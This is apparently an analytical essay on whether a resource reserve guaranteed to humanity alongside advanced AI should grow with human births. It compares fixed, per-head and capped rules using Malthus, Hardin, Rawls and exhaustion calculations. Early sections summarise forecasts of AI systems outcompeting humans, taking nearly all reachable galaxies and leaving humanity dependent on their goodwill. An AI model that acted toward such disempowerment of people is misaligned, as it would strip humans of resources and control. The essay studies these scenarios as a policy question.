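# Does humanity's claim to resources grow with its population?

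## A reserved share for humanity, and three rules for how it meets births

Some philosophers, economists and forecasters think that AI systems may one day hold most of the world's land, energy, matter and income. Several of them propose that humanity should then be guaranteed a reserve of resources, whatever happens to the rest. These proposals usually describe the reserve as it would stand on its first day, but the population can grow after that. A reserve that gave each of eight billion people a fortune would give each of eighty billion a tenth as much, unless the reserve grew too. Anyone who proposes a reserve therefore has to decide whether it should grow, and whether the resources for new people should come from their parents, from humanity as a whole or from the AI systems.

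Few writers have directly addressed this question for AI. Philosophers, lawyers and demographers have argued for much longer about the related issues of the land of small peoples, welfare payments, and what one generation owes the next.

### Why AI systems might come to hold most resources

The usual argument starts with wages. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects advanced AI to reduce the role of labour in the economy even as productivity rises to unprecedented levels. Most people live on what they earn, so if he is right, they will depend on what they own or what others transfer to them.

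Humans could also lose ownership of resources. In its more extreme scenarios, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems outcompeting humans for land, energy and raw materials. The prices of these inputs rise even as the economy produces more, and necessities become harder to afford. Where an AI system gets more out of a hectare or a kilowatt than a human does, there is pressure to move that resource out of human use. As human customers account for less of total spending, firms have less reason to make resource-hungry goods for them. Company law could be another route to this loss. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses corporations that AI systems would run and grants that successful ones will accumulate resources, but replies that humans would keep the vote, and with it the power to regulate AI.

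Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add a reason based on numbers. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether an AI or a copy of a human brain. Anyone with the hardware could copy such a mind quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does in several centuries. If their makers keep producing them until a copy's wage only just covers its cost, wages fall toward the minimum a machine needs to keep running, which may be less than a human needs to live. Digital minds would probably also be cheaper to sustain. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an energy budget that sustains either one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, so the same energy supports 120 times as much life when it goes to digital minds.

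None of these forecasts is settled. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios for assuming, openly or tacitly, uninterrupted technical progress. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that early advantages in ownership tend to wear away through trade, and that democracies can break up firms that grow too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil. *On Owning Galaxies*, by contrast, criticizes the belief that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and *Dos Capital* questions the presumption that humans will keep most capital once AI systems and robots multiply without limit and can replace all human labour. If these last two are right, humans could not secure a reserve just by keeping their shares, because it would depend on what the AI systems, or whoever directs them, choose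 to honour.

### Why a very small share might be enough

The case for a small reserve rests on how large the total could become. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman said that humanity uses about 10¹³ watts, while about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Harvesting 5 or 10 per cent of that sunlight would supply something like a million watts per person, and a human body runs on 100. One ten-thousandth of the sunlight that strikes the Earth is about twice what humanity uses today, and the Earth catches only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The blogger Scott Alexander jokes in the title of his Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* that even the worst-off people in a rich world after AI might own a moon each.

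Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for dividing resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", their term for beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives all of them to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans.

Shulman and Bostrom judge policy C by two standards. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being, prefers B. On this view value rises roughly in proportion to the resources that super-beneficiaries hold, so giving up 0.01 per cent of the resources loses about 0.01 per cent of the value, and C is approximately 99.99 per cent as good as B. From what they call an ordinary human perspective, A is best, but C "may also be 90+% as desirable". Digital minds would create wealth many orders of magnitude above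 today's total, and humans could benefit from only a limited amount of it. If the total came to a million times present wealth, humanity's 0.01 per cent under C would still be a hundred times everything it now has.

The first score is close to arithmetic. The second is a judgement that Shulman and Bostrom offer without a derivation, and it depends on how quickly extra resources lose value for a human being. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* disputes that they lose value quickly. It argues that although nobody needs a thousand mansions, the number of years a person can live or think rises almost in line with the energy they have, so someone with one galaxy must die roughly a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand. If so, C would be worth far less to humans than 90 per cent of A. The 90 per cent figure looks fairly safe for food, housing, health and lives of familiar length,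 but weak for people who want to live as long as physics allows.

Shulman and Bostrom think it wise to make C more likely and both A and B less likely, because this hedges against moral error, respects the variety of moral views, and gives each side something to lose by fighting. They think it is easier to describe such a future than to find an arrangement that keeps one party from trampling the other later, when digital minds outnumber and outpace the humans it protects. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* offers some hope because sparing humanity would take few resources. It forecasts that AI systems will probably take almost all of the roughly four billion reachable galaxies, but that even a slight concern for humanity would lead them to keep it alive and well, much as humans would presumably spare a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so took almost no resources. One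 commenter replied that the sunlight Earth needs may be worth as little to such systems as a couple of dollars to a billionaire, yet the billionaire does not hand you a couple of dollars.

### A floor for each person and a floor for the whole

Shulman and Bostrom do not say how many humans would live on the 0.01 per cent. With eight billion, each would have a little over twelve quadrillionths of all resources, and with eighty billion, a little over one. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) does take the number of people into account. It lists three minimum levels for humanity's share, which Bostrom and Shulman call "plausible but decreasingly strong" and stress that they do not firmly endorse. The first is that everybody should get access to at least a fantastically good life. The second is that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of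 the resources in the accessible universe, assuming that no extraterrestrials have a claim on it. The third is that incumbent humanity should control a significant fraction of all accessible resources and wealth, for example 10 per cent, with a broad distribution.

Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* estimates that probes from Earth could reach about 4 × 10²⁰ stars, so each person's floor of one quadrillionth would be some 400,000 stars.

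The second floor is an amount per person, so its total grows with each birth, while the third is a single amount for everyone together. A quadrillionth each for eight billion people adds up to 0.0008 per cent of everything, well inside policy C's 0.01 per cent. The total reaches 0.01 per cent at 100 billion people and 10 per cent at 100 trillion. Both floors are minimums, so they never strictly contradict each other. But if humanity got only the 10 per cent, then past 100 trillion people someone would have to either raise that share or abandon the individual floor.

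The wording also leaves unclear who counts. "Everybody" could mean everyone alive when the resources change hands, or everyone who is ever born. "Incumbent humanity" suggests the people already there, whose descendants would live on what they inherit. Bostrom and Shulman also think it possible that past generations should count as equal beneficiaries, since one can carry out the wishes of the dead. They find it very plausible that the dead should get some consideration, such as more than 1 per cent of humanity's allocation.

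### Three rules

Suppose 100 people share a reserve of 1,000 units equally, so that each has 10, and their number then grows to 200.

Suppose 100 people share a reserve of 1,000 units, and the population doubles. Under a fixed total, the reserve stays the same size and each person's share halves from 10 units to 5, a fall called dilution. Under a per-head share, the reserve grows by 10 units for every human born. It doubles to 2,000, everyone still has 10, and the extra 1,000 units come from whoever holds the rest of the world's resources. Under a capped per-head share, the reserve grows in the same way up to a stated ceiling. If the ceiling is 1,500 units, each person keeps 10 units until the population reaches 150, and dilution begins with the next birth.

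| People | Fixed total | Per-head share | Capped per-head share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 units, 10 each | 1,000 units, 10 each | 1,000 units, 10 each |
| 150 | 1,000 units, 6.7 each | 1,500 units, 10 each | 1,500 units, 10 each |
| 200 | 1,000 units, 5 each | 2,000 units, 10 each | 1,500 units, 7.5 each |

If a person needs at least 4 units to live, the fixed total can support 250 people and the capped share 375. The per-head share has no such limit until the reserve includes all resources. These figures assume that everyone gets an equal share. If parents instead divided their own portions among their children, childless people would keep their 10 units and larger families would have less per person.

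Policy C, read literally, is a fixed total, and the quadrillionth floor is a per-head share if "everybody" includes people not yet born. Recent proposals mix the two forms. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a scenario in which, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises it, each person receives a yearly "citizen's dividend". The dividend is tied to the production of computing power and rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. This is a per-head payment, but births would hardly matter while it grew that fast. The scenario's epilogue treats galaxies, which are finite, separately, and suggests releasing them in stages, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century and 10 per cent in a millennium. A reader of *Contra AI 2040* objected that people would break such a scheme by cloning themselves, or by reproducing very fast and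 bringing up children loyal to their aims. The objection applies wherever later portions depend on population.

Another option is to divide space resources equally among all present and future people from the start. Goldstein and Salib report that the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse raised this idea without endorsing it. In principle, it spares later generations any dilution of their shares, but someone would have to guess how many people will ever live. Goldstein and Salib instead object that dividing a resource into many tiny holdings makes it hard to strike deals over it and lets any one holder block its use.

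The per-head rule faces its most serious problem when digital minds can also claim under it. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone funded by taxes. If fast-copying digital minds had as good a claim to it as humans, they would soon exhaust what the state could pay, and an equal stipend would fall below what a human needs to live. Humans cannot multiply that fast, so the example proves little about human births, but it shows that a per-head guarantee depends on a limit to the number of claimants.

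### What population ethics adds

Limiting the number of people conflicts with procreative liberty, the freedom to decide whether to have children and how many. Shulman and Bostrom, who call it "reproductive liberty", note that restrictions they consider for digital minds would infringe it if applied to humans.

Whether additional people are good in themselves is a separate question. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its total well-being, so adding good lives improves it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this second view in 1973 by saying that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people".

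In the example, growth from 100 to 200 people under the fixed total leaves the first hundred with half of what they had. On a person-affecting view, this is a loss to them that no gain offsets, since the newcomers would have missed nothing by never existing. On the total view, growth is an improvement if a life on 5 units contains more than half the well-being of a life on 10, which is very probably true if the units are plentiful.

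Under the per-head share, the two views can swap positions on human births. The first hundred people lose nothing, so a person-affecting view gives no reason to object on their behalf, though it may give one on behalf of existing digital minds who give up the extra 1,000 units. On the total view, the births must now be weighed against the well-being those units would have produced elsewhere. If digital minds draw far more well-being from each unit, every human birth that enlarges the reserve lowers the total. Someone who holds the total view may therefore welcome a large human population inside a fixed reserve but oppose enlarging the reserve to accommodate one.

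Few people hold the strict person-affecting view, which Shulman and Bostrom point out would give the present generation no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of later ones. Weaker versions give existing people some extra weight without ignoring everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone unsure which view is correct might set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even while thinking that digital minds would probably make better use of everything. They add that the person-affecting complications no longer apply once the new beings exist. The same must hold for children. Even if nobody had a reason to create a child, that child's claim to food is just as strong.

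There are four main views about what should happen to the reserve. Some writers think the share should stay fixed and that its holders should manage their own population growth. Others think the share should grow with every birth. A third group would leave people free to have children but make parents pay for the extra claims. A fourth group thinks a population limit, whether agreed or imposed, can be a fair condition of living beside AI, while its opponents think no such limit can be fair. These writers disagree about whether human numbers would keep growing at all, whether guaranteed provision raises birth rates, what the right to found a family includes, what happened when peoples with reserved shares grew in number, what effects coercive population programmes had, how small bounded communities have limited their own numbers, and whether one generation may bind later ones to a limit.

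## How long a fixed reserve lasts while its population grows

A fixed total can last indefinitely if the human population stops growing. If the population keeps growing at a steady rate, each person's share eventually falls below any given level, and a larger reserve delays this by less than most people would expect. This argument is more than two centuries old.

### Malthus and his critics

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus argued that an unchecked population grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in each period, while its food supply grows only arithmetically, by the same amount each time. In the 1807 edition he put the doubling time of an unchecked population at 25 years. If the food supply also doubled in the first 25 years, and then rose by that same amount every 25 years, after 225 years the population would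 be 512 times its starting size and the food supply ten times. Since people cannot live without food, something must hold their numbers down to what the land can feed. Malthus thought that misery, or the fear of it, does this constantly, and that a large part of mankind must feel it severely.

Bret Devereaux, a historian of the Roman world, accepts Malthus's logic in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a post on his blog ACOUP. If population grows exponentially and resources grow linearly forever, general poverty has to follow. He also finds "Malthusian interactions" in the historical record, most clearly around the Black Death, with wages under pressure before it and often rising afterward.

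Devereaux rejects Malthus's premises. Malthus wrote while Britain was entering the demographic transition, when death rates fall before birth rates do and the population grows very fast in between. He took this phase for a permanent rule, but each society that has gone through it has done so only once. Devereaux cites an expected peak in world population of around 10.5 billion later this century, and says farmers can already grow enough food for that many people. Before industrialization, populations grew so slowly that an invasion, a plague or a new farming technique often arrived before they reached the limit Malthus described. Devereaux adds that two societies with the same amount of grain per person can live very differently if only one has aqueducts, tiled roofs and good pottery.

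The historical evidence is disputed. In the comments on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a forum post about ways to avoid a future of near-subsistence living, one reader points out that Tuscany did not regain its 1350 population peak until 1850. This is hard to reconcile with Malthus's theory, in which population grows whenever there is spare food. Another reader replies to the sceptics that income per head hardly grew for a million years, as the theory predicts. Both can be right, because a limit on resources can keep incomes low over a very long period while war and disease determine one region's population over a few centuries.

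Much of the case against Malthus is that people kept raising the limit on how large a population could be supported. They cannot increase a fixed reserve, although they may learn to get more out of each unit. The other part of the case is that population growth rates fall, which applies fully to a fixed reserve.

### The time to exhaustion

Suppose N people live on the reserve today and their number grows at a rate r per year. After t years there are N × e^(rt) of them. Suppose also that the reserve can provide some chosen amount per person to at most K people. It reaches that limit at the time T when N × e^(rT) = K. Dividing by N and taking natural logarithms gives

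T = ln(K/N) / r

The formula assumes that growth is steady, that everyone gets an equal share and that people can use the whole reserve from the first day.

The 0.01 per cent that humanity gets under policy C of Shulman and Bostrom is enough for 100 billion people at one quadrillionth each. With 8.2 billion people now, K/N is about 12.2, its natural logarithm is 2.5, and at 1 per cent growth the reserve lasts about 250 years. A reserve of 10 per cent is enough for 100 trillion people, so K/N is about 12,200, its logarithm is 9.4, and the reserve lasts about 940 years. The larger reserve is a thousand times the size of the smaller one but lasts only about 690 years longer. At this growth rate, each doubling of the reserve adds about 69 years, whatever its size.

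The growth rate matters far more, because halving it doubles the time the reserve lasts. One per cent a year is on the high side for this century. In *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, Basten, Lutz and Scherbov find that a world fertility rate of about 2.5 children per woman would bring the population to between 33 and 37 billion by 2200, or growth of 0.8 to 0.9 per cent a year. A rate of about 1.5 would reduce the population to between 2.3 and 2.9 billion by 2200, so the reserve would never fill.

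Populations that can copy themselves are at the other extreme. A population of 8.2 billion that doubles every year reaches 100 billion in 3.6 years and 100 trillion in 13.6, which is how long the two reserves last. This arithmetic is behind Bostrom and Shulman's remark that, once minds can reproduce quickly and cheaply, a universal safety net needs rules on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run". Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about humans by imagining a biochemical reactor that turns garden debris into a baby every few minutes. They think it likely that societies would then limit how fast people could reproduce, because otherwise a few enthusiasts would bankrupt any welfare system. About 870,000 such reactors, each producing a baby every five minutes, could fill the 0.01 per cent reserve in a year.

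### Dilution and destitution

When population growth brings the 0.01 per cent reserve to its limit, each person still has about 400,000 stars, far more than they need to subsist.

If the reserve were only the Sun and each person used 10 kilowatts, it would last about 2,900 years at 1 per cent population growth. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, puts the Sun's output at about two billion times the sunlight that falls on the Earth, which makes roughly 4 × 10²⁶ watts, enough for 4 × 10²² people. Ten kilowatts is about eight times what the average person uses now, on Carl Shulman's figure for world energy use. The Sun would last more than eleven times as long at this rate as 0.01 per cent of the accessible universe would at 400,000 stars a head.

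| Reserve and amount per person | People supported | 0.1% growth | 1% growth | Doubling every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of resources, one quadrillionth each | 100 billion | 2,500 years | 250 years | 90 years |
| 10% of resources, one quadrillionth each | 100 trillion | 9,400 years | 940 years | 340 years |
| The Sun's output, 10 kW each | 4 × 10²² | 29,000 years | 2,900 years | 1,050 years |

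The choice of 10 kilowatts per person makes little difference. Newberry estimates that the Solar System could support about 20 quintillion people, which allows each about 20 megawatts, 2,000 times as much. At 1 per cent growth, the population would reach that limit after about 2,160 years. If people could live on the 100 watts that a human body uses, the Sun could support the same growth for about 3,400 years.

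In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes what life near the limit might be like. Most humans in a Malthusian future, he writes, might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", unable to afford the anti-aging medicine, virtual reality and pleasure drugs that would exist. *Superintelligence 18*, a post written for an online reading group, quotes the passage but doubts that this outcome is likely, because humans would do quite well if they held some capital, kept most of it and did not multiply enormously. The table supports this doubt as far as births are concerned. At 1 per cent growth, human reproduction would take thousands of years to reduce a reserve the size of the Sun's output to 10 kilowatts a head. If Bostrom's rentiers appear much sooner, the likelier causes are that humans start with very little, lose what they have or face rising prices for necessities.

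The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks near-subsistence incomes are likely in the long run, takes a harder line in the discussion under the post. Universal abundance, he says, requires people to coordinate on strong limits to population growth. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* lists six ways in which the world might escape his forecast:

- a world government limits births;
- strong defences let nations or smaller communities limit their own numbers and keep outsiders away;
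- nations that put too much into raising people and too little into building machines fall behind, and either change course or lose out to stronger powers;
- economic growth continues without limit;
- ideas and causes draw people's resources away from having children;
- disease, war or some other disaster regularly cuts the population back.

Five of the six affect the number of people, while unlimited growth affects what the reserve can provide. Hanson replies to the second that strong defences might keep incomes high inside the nations that limit their populations, but would not keep the world's median income high. Anyone who relies on a fixed total to keep people well off therefore has to address population.

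### Settling other stars

Expanding into space would not let resources keep up indefinitely with a population that grows at a constant rate. A comment under *Ems Like Alters?*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, explains that a population spreading through three-dimensional space gains resources at best in proportion to the cube of time. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years settlers can have reached only the stars within t light years. The volume of that sphere is proportional to t³, so its annual growth rate is 3/t, which is 3 per cent after 100 years and 1 per cent after 300, and keeps falling. From year 300 onward, a population growing at 1 per cent a year grows faster than the space it can reach. It also outgrows a reserve defined as a percentage of everything settled so far, since the reserve cannot grow faster than the sphere.

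Shortage comes long after year 300, because by then the sphere contains far more than people need, and they take a long time to use up the surplus. Suppose there are four stars in every thousand cubic light years, roughly the density near the Sun, that each shines as brightly as the Sun, and that settlers travel at the speed of light and capture all of each star's output on arrival. At 10 kilowatts a head, a population growing at 1 per cent a year would need all the energy available after about 5,100 years. It would then be using some two billion stars, which would have supported its growth for about 2,200 years longer than the Sun alone. The true time would be shorter, since most stars are dimmer than the Sun and a sphere of this size would extend beyond the thin disc of the Milky Way.

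A fixed reserve would last forever if the value people got from each unit of matter and energy could always grow as fast as the population. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* notes Hanson's earlier statement that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. Hanson replies that he cannot prove that future physics will set such a limit, but that present physics is good enough to estimate one. A commenter suggests that people might send their surplus population into newly created universes, and Hanson answers that being able to create a universe does not mean being able to push 10⁷⁰ creatures into it. Nobody in the discussion shows how value per unit could keep growing as fast as the population.

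### Very long lives

People living beside advanced AI might also live far longer than people do now, but whether this would fill a reserve quickly depends almost entirely on births. *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (Gavrilov and Gavrilova, 2010) shows that if nobody dies and each generation is smaller than the last by a constant ratio, the population approaches a ceiling. That ratio, q, is half the number of children per couple. A starting population N has qN children, q²N grandchildren and so on, so the total is N(1 + q + q² + …), which equals N/(1 − q) when q is below 1. With one child per couple, q is one half, and the population approaches twice its starting size.

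If nobody died and every couple had two children, each generation would be as large as the first, so the population would grow by the same number each time. With even slightly more than two children per couple, growth is exponential. *Longevity = Overpopulation*, published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, therefore concludes that making people die at 80 is an inefficient way to prevent overpopulation.

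The next table applies this to the two reserves at one quadrillionth per person, assuming nobody dies, generations are 30 years apart and all 8.2 billion people alive today have yet to have their children. The last assumption exaggerates early growth, because many of today's adults have already had theirs.

| Children per couple | Population in the long run | Reaches 100 billion | Reaches 100 trillion |
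|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | levels off at 16.4 billion | never | never |
| 1.5 | levels off at 32.8 billion | never | never |
| 2 | gains 8.2 billion each generation | after 340 years | after 370,000 years |
| 2.1 | grows exponentially | after 260 years | after 3,900 years |
| 3 | grows exponentially | after 115 years | after 615 years |

If no one dies and each couple has exactly two children, the population grows linearly, so a reserve a thousand times larger lasts about a thousand times longer. At 2.1 children per couple, the larger reserve lasts 3,900 years instead of 370,000. Where people do die, 2.1 children per couple keeps a population stable. If such a population stopped dying and kept the same family size, it would start to grow exponentially, though slowly at first.

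The real starting point in much of the world is lower than that. Gavrilov and Gavrilova tested their argument on Sweden, which keeps unusually detailed records. More's *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer* reports their baseline, in which a population of 9 million in 2005 shrinks by a third by 2105 if lifespans do not change. Under their most radical scenario for defeating aging, it grows by at most 22 per cent over the century. IEET gives a larger increase, 30 per cent after 50 years, if death disappears entirely in Sweden. In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, the two demographers say that the whole world would need a separate study, which would produce a set of scenarios that depend on future fertility.

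Longer lives also change who loses when a fixed total is divided among a growing population. With today's lifespans, most of the loss would fall on people not yet born. If the population grows at 1 per cent a year, someone who lives for 80 years keeps 45 per cent of their original share, while someone who lives for a thousand years keeps about one part in 22,000.

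## The view that the share is fixed and growth is the holders' own affair

Defenders of a fixed share hold that it can be fair even if its holders' descendants eventually outgrow it. They argue that once humanity has a fair share, humans decide how many people will live on it, and nobody owes them more because their numbers rose. The American philosopher John Rawls worked out a view of this kind for nations in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his account of the principles that just societies would accept in dealing with one another.

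### Two societies that begin equal

Rawls uses "people" to mean, roughly, a society with its own territory, government and common culture. Its territory has to support it in perpetuity. He argues that any asset tends to deteriorate unless a definite agent looks after it and bears the loss for failing to do so. For a territory, that agent is the people itself, acting through its government, so it is responsible for the size of its population as well as for its land. If it lets its population outgrow the land, it may not solve the problem by conquest, or by migrating into another people's territory without that people's consent.

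Rawls then imagines two societies with the same wealth and population. Both are just or at least decent, give women equal justice, and have rather fast population growth. In one, women flourish in politics and the economy, growth gradually falls to zero, and wealth builds up. In the other, growth stays high because of religious and social values that its women freely hold. Some decades later, the first society is twice as wealthy as the second. Rawls says it owes the second no transfers, because both peoples were free, responsible and able to make their own decisions. He reaches the same answer about a society that saves and industrializes while its neighbour prefers a more leisurely life.

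He is arguing against a principle of global equality that sets no point at which transfers stop. Suppose two societies each have 100 people and 1,000 units of resources, and one of them doubles to 200 people. Without transfers, its members have 5 units each, while their neighbours still have 10. A rule that keeps everyone equal would give all 300 people about 6.7 units each, which takes about 333 units from the society that stopped growing. If the growing society doubles again, to 400, the transfer rises to 600 units and everyone has 4, so the people who limited their numbers have lost more than half of what they had.

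Rawls, however, thinks well-off peoples must help any "burdened society", one that lacks the traditions, skills or resources to govern itself justly, until it can manage its own affairs. He calls a country's population policy crucial, but adds that the duty to assist is "in no way diminished". On his definition, a people that grew until it could no longer sustain just institutions would seem to qualify for help again. Applied to a reserve, this keeps the total fixed until each person's share would fall below a minimum. If the minimum is 4 units, a reserve of 1,000 stays the same size until there are 250 people and then has to grow by 4 units for each additional person. Under a capped per-head share, by contrast, the total grows first and stops later.

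The example also depends on the growth being voluntary. Rawls assumes that neither religion nor social position coerces the women of the faster-growing society, and he admits that this needs more discussion than he gives it. Where women cannot refuse to have children, his reason for leaving the society to bear the consequences no longer applies. He also thinks a society can take responsibility for its numbers without using force. Citing the economist Amartya Sen, he notes that the birth rate in the Indian state of Kerala, which had empowered women to vote, study and own property, fell from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991, while China's, under harsh restrictions on family size, fell from 2.8 to 2.0.

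### Private gain and shared cost

Rawls's argument is about who should be responsible for growth, while the biologist Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, based his on what happens when nobody is. He imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives all the proceeds from selling it but bears only a fraction of the cost of the extra grazing, which all the herdsmen share. He and the others therefore keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

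Children have a similar effect on a reserve that people share equally. If 100 people share 1,000 units and one couple has a child, each of the 101 people gets 9.9 units. The couple's household receives 29.7 units instead of 20, and each of the other 98 people loses about a tenth of a unit. If every couple does the same, everyone's share shrinks. But a herdsman sells his cow, while parents spend most of a child's share on the child, so sharing the cost removes a reason to have fewer children without making children profitable.

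A fixed total therefore solves only half of Hardin's problem. It stops humanity from shifting the burden of its growth onto the holders of everything else, but inside the reserve each couple can still shift most of the burden of having children onto other humans.

Hardin next argued that if every family lived only on its own resources, parents who had too many children would leave fewer descendants, because some of the children would die. The ornithologist David Lack had found a similar check among birds. A welfare state removes this check by feeding every child. Hardin concluded that a society is bound for tragedy if it lets people have as many children as they like and also gives each newborn an equal right to what is shared. He therefore rejected a 1967 statement, agreed by some 30 nations, that left decisions about family size irrevocably to the family. But his argument is against combining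 the two policies, so giving up either the freedom to breed or the equal right would avoid the tragedy. He gave up the freedom to breed, although he also observed that private property protects a pasture from overuse.

Hardin thought that appeals to people to have fewer children defeat themselves, because those who ignore them have more children and pass on their attitude, whether through genes or upbringing. Suppose half of all couples heed the appeal and have one child, the other half have three, and all the children grow up to copy their parents and marry others who do the same. The restrained group makes up a quarter of the next generation, a tenth of the one after that and less than 4 per cent of the third. He added that appeals to conscience do harm in the short run, because people hear that others will condemn them if they refuse, and at the same time pick up the hint that others will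 think them fools if they comply.

The selection argument is valid, but the speed of selection depends on how faithfully children copy their parents. The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, from whom Hardin took the argument, thought the process might well take hundreds of generations, or many thousands of years. Birth rates have fallen across much of the world in far less time, even though large families had the same selective advantage throughout. For a reserve that fills in 250 years, selection against restraint matters less than whatever else changes the birth rate in that time.

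Hardin's remedy is "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". This can include taxes and parking meters, which make it increasingly expensive to park all day without forbidding it. He compares this with compulsory taxation, which people grumble about but accept because voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that many small communities had managed their commons well under their own rules.

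One of the better arguments for a fixed total rests on Hardin's phrase "the people affected". Under a per-head share, each human birth takes resources from the holders of the remainder, so by Hardin's test they could claim a say in how many children humans have. Under a fixed total, each birth reduces only other humans' shares, so only humans have standing to agree on a limit. Anyone who wants humans alone to decide about human births therefore has reason to prefer a fixed total. A human majority could still abuse that power. Hardin worried about the "family, the religion, the race, or the class" that might adopt large families as a way to gain power, and a limit that a majority designs with such a group in mind would be hard to call mutual.

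### The lifeboat and the ratchet

Six years later, Hardin's *Lifeboat Ethics* (1974) applied this reasoning to aid and immigration. Hardin compares each rich nation to a lifeboat with 50 people aboard and room for 60, surrounded by 100 people in the water. If the passengers take in everyone, the boat sinks and they all drown. If they take in ten, they have to choose which ten, and they lose their margin of safety against crop disease or bad weather. Hardin would admit nobody. He tells passengers who feel guilty about their good luck to get out and yield their places to others.

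Keeping a safety margin is good advice for anyone living on a fixed total. If the reserve of 1,000 units holds the 250 people it can support, any loss kills someone. If the population stops at 208, which leaves the same one-sixth margin as the lifeboat, the reserve can lose a sixth of its output before anyone falls below the 4 units they need to live.

The lifeboat comparison, however, fits only a reserve that starts close to the subsistence level. In a blog post also titled *Lifeboat Ethics*, the philosopher Mandle (2004) complains that the essay never gives the boat's capacity or suggests how to work it out. He asks whether the rich are in an overloaded boat or on a luxury liner with plenty of room. A reserve of 0.01 per cent of all reachable resources would be like the liner, since each of 100 billion people could still have 400,000 stars. Existing holders would lose part of a fortune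 as more people shared the reserve, which is a real loss, but it would not threaten their survival.

Hardin's other argument in the essay is against a world food bank that any country could draw on in an emergency. Without one, he argues, crop failures and famines would periodically reduce a poor country's population, and its rulers would learn to store grain in good years. The food bank would let the population survive each shortage and keep growing, so the next shortage would involve more people and call for more aid. In a longer version of the essay, published in *BioScience* the same year, he compares the food bank to the pawl of a ratchet, the catch that lets a wheel turn forward but not back.

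Hardin illustrates the burden of sharing with 210 million Americans growing at 0.8 per cent a year and 210 million people in seven poorer countries growing at 3.3 per cent. If the two groups pooled everything and shared it equally, each American would at first share with one other person. After 87 years there would be 420 million Americans and 3.54 billion others, so each American would share with more than eight people. He concedes that the trends may not continue.

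The ecologists William Murdoch and Allan Oaten replied in *Population and Food* (1975) that the ratchet leaves out how better conditions affect birth rates. Parents who expect their children to survive, and who have some security, health care and schooling, tend to want fewer children. Aid that provides these things could therefore slow population growth instead of speeding it up. A commenter on Mandle's post, who had taught the essay, makes the same point, writing that the richest countries have the lowest birth rates and that "People aren't yeast cells". If Murdoch and Oaten are right, the ratchet is not a general law, though it could still operate wherever aid kept people alive and changed nothing else.

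The disagreement matters most when the total is fixed but people are guaranteed a minimum like Rawls's. If people living at the minimum keep having large families, each round of aid leaves more people to help in the next, and the reserve can't stay fixed. If security lowers their birth rate, the guarantee takes few resources and the need for aid eventually ends. Evidence on how guaranteed provision affects birth rates is therefore directly relevant.

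Another ecologist, Vandermeer (1976), argued in *Hardin's Lifeboat Adrift* that widespread hunger does not prove overpopulation. Having too many people for the available food must cause widespread hunger, but many people will also go hungry if a few hold most of the food, even when the population is not growing. He compared population densities, which were 315 people per square kilometre in the Netherlands and 228 in Great Britain but 164 in India, 20 in Ethiopia and 4 in Bolivia. The figures are rough evidence, since countries differ in soil and some import much of their food, but they show that crowding alone does not explain hunger. Likewise, some people in a reserve might be poor because others hold most of it, and a lower birth rate would not cure that.

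In *Lifeboat Earth*, Nell (1975), better known as Onora O'Neill, raised the question of who owns the boat. She starts from the right not to be killed unjustifiably and argues that people have a duty to try to prevent and postpone famine deaths. Those who do nothing bear some of the blame. In one of her cases, a boat carries enough for everyone, but some passengers control the food and water. If they withhold it until others die, they have killed them, and a claim to own the provisions does not excuse it. Some deaths can be unavoidable only when there is too little for everyone.

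Hardin partly answered this in his earlier paper, where he granted that private property with inheritance is unjust but accepted it because "Injustice is preferable to total ruin." Whether that answer applies depends on how close ruin is. If humanity holds 0.01 per cent of all resources and doubles in number, keeping the same amount per head would take another 0.01 per cent, about a ten-thousandth of what the other holders have, which would ruin nobody. But if the population grew by 1 per cent a year, humanity's share would rise from 0.01 per cent to everything in about 920 years. The other holders could not honestly claim that the first few doublings would ruin them, but they could reasonably refuse to promise that the share will always grow with the population.

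### Later generations and what they inherit

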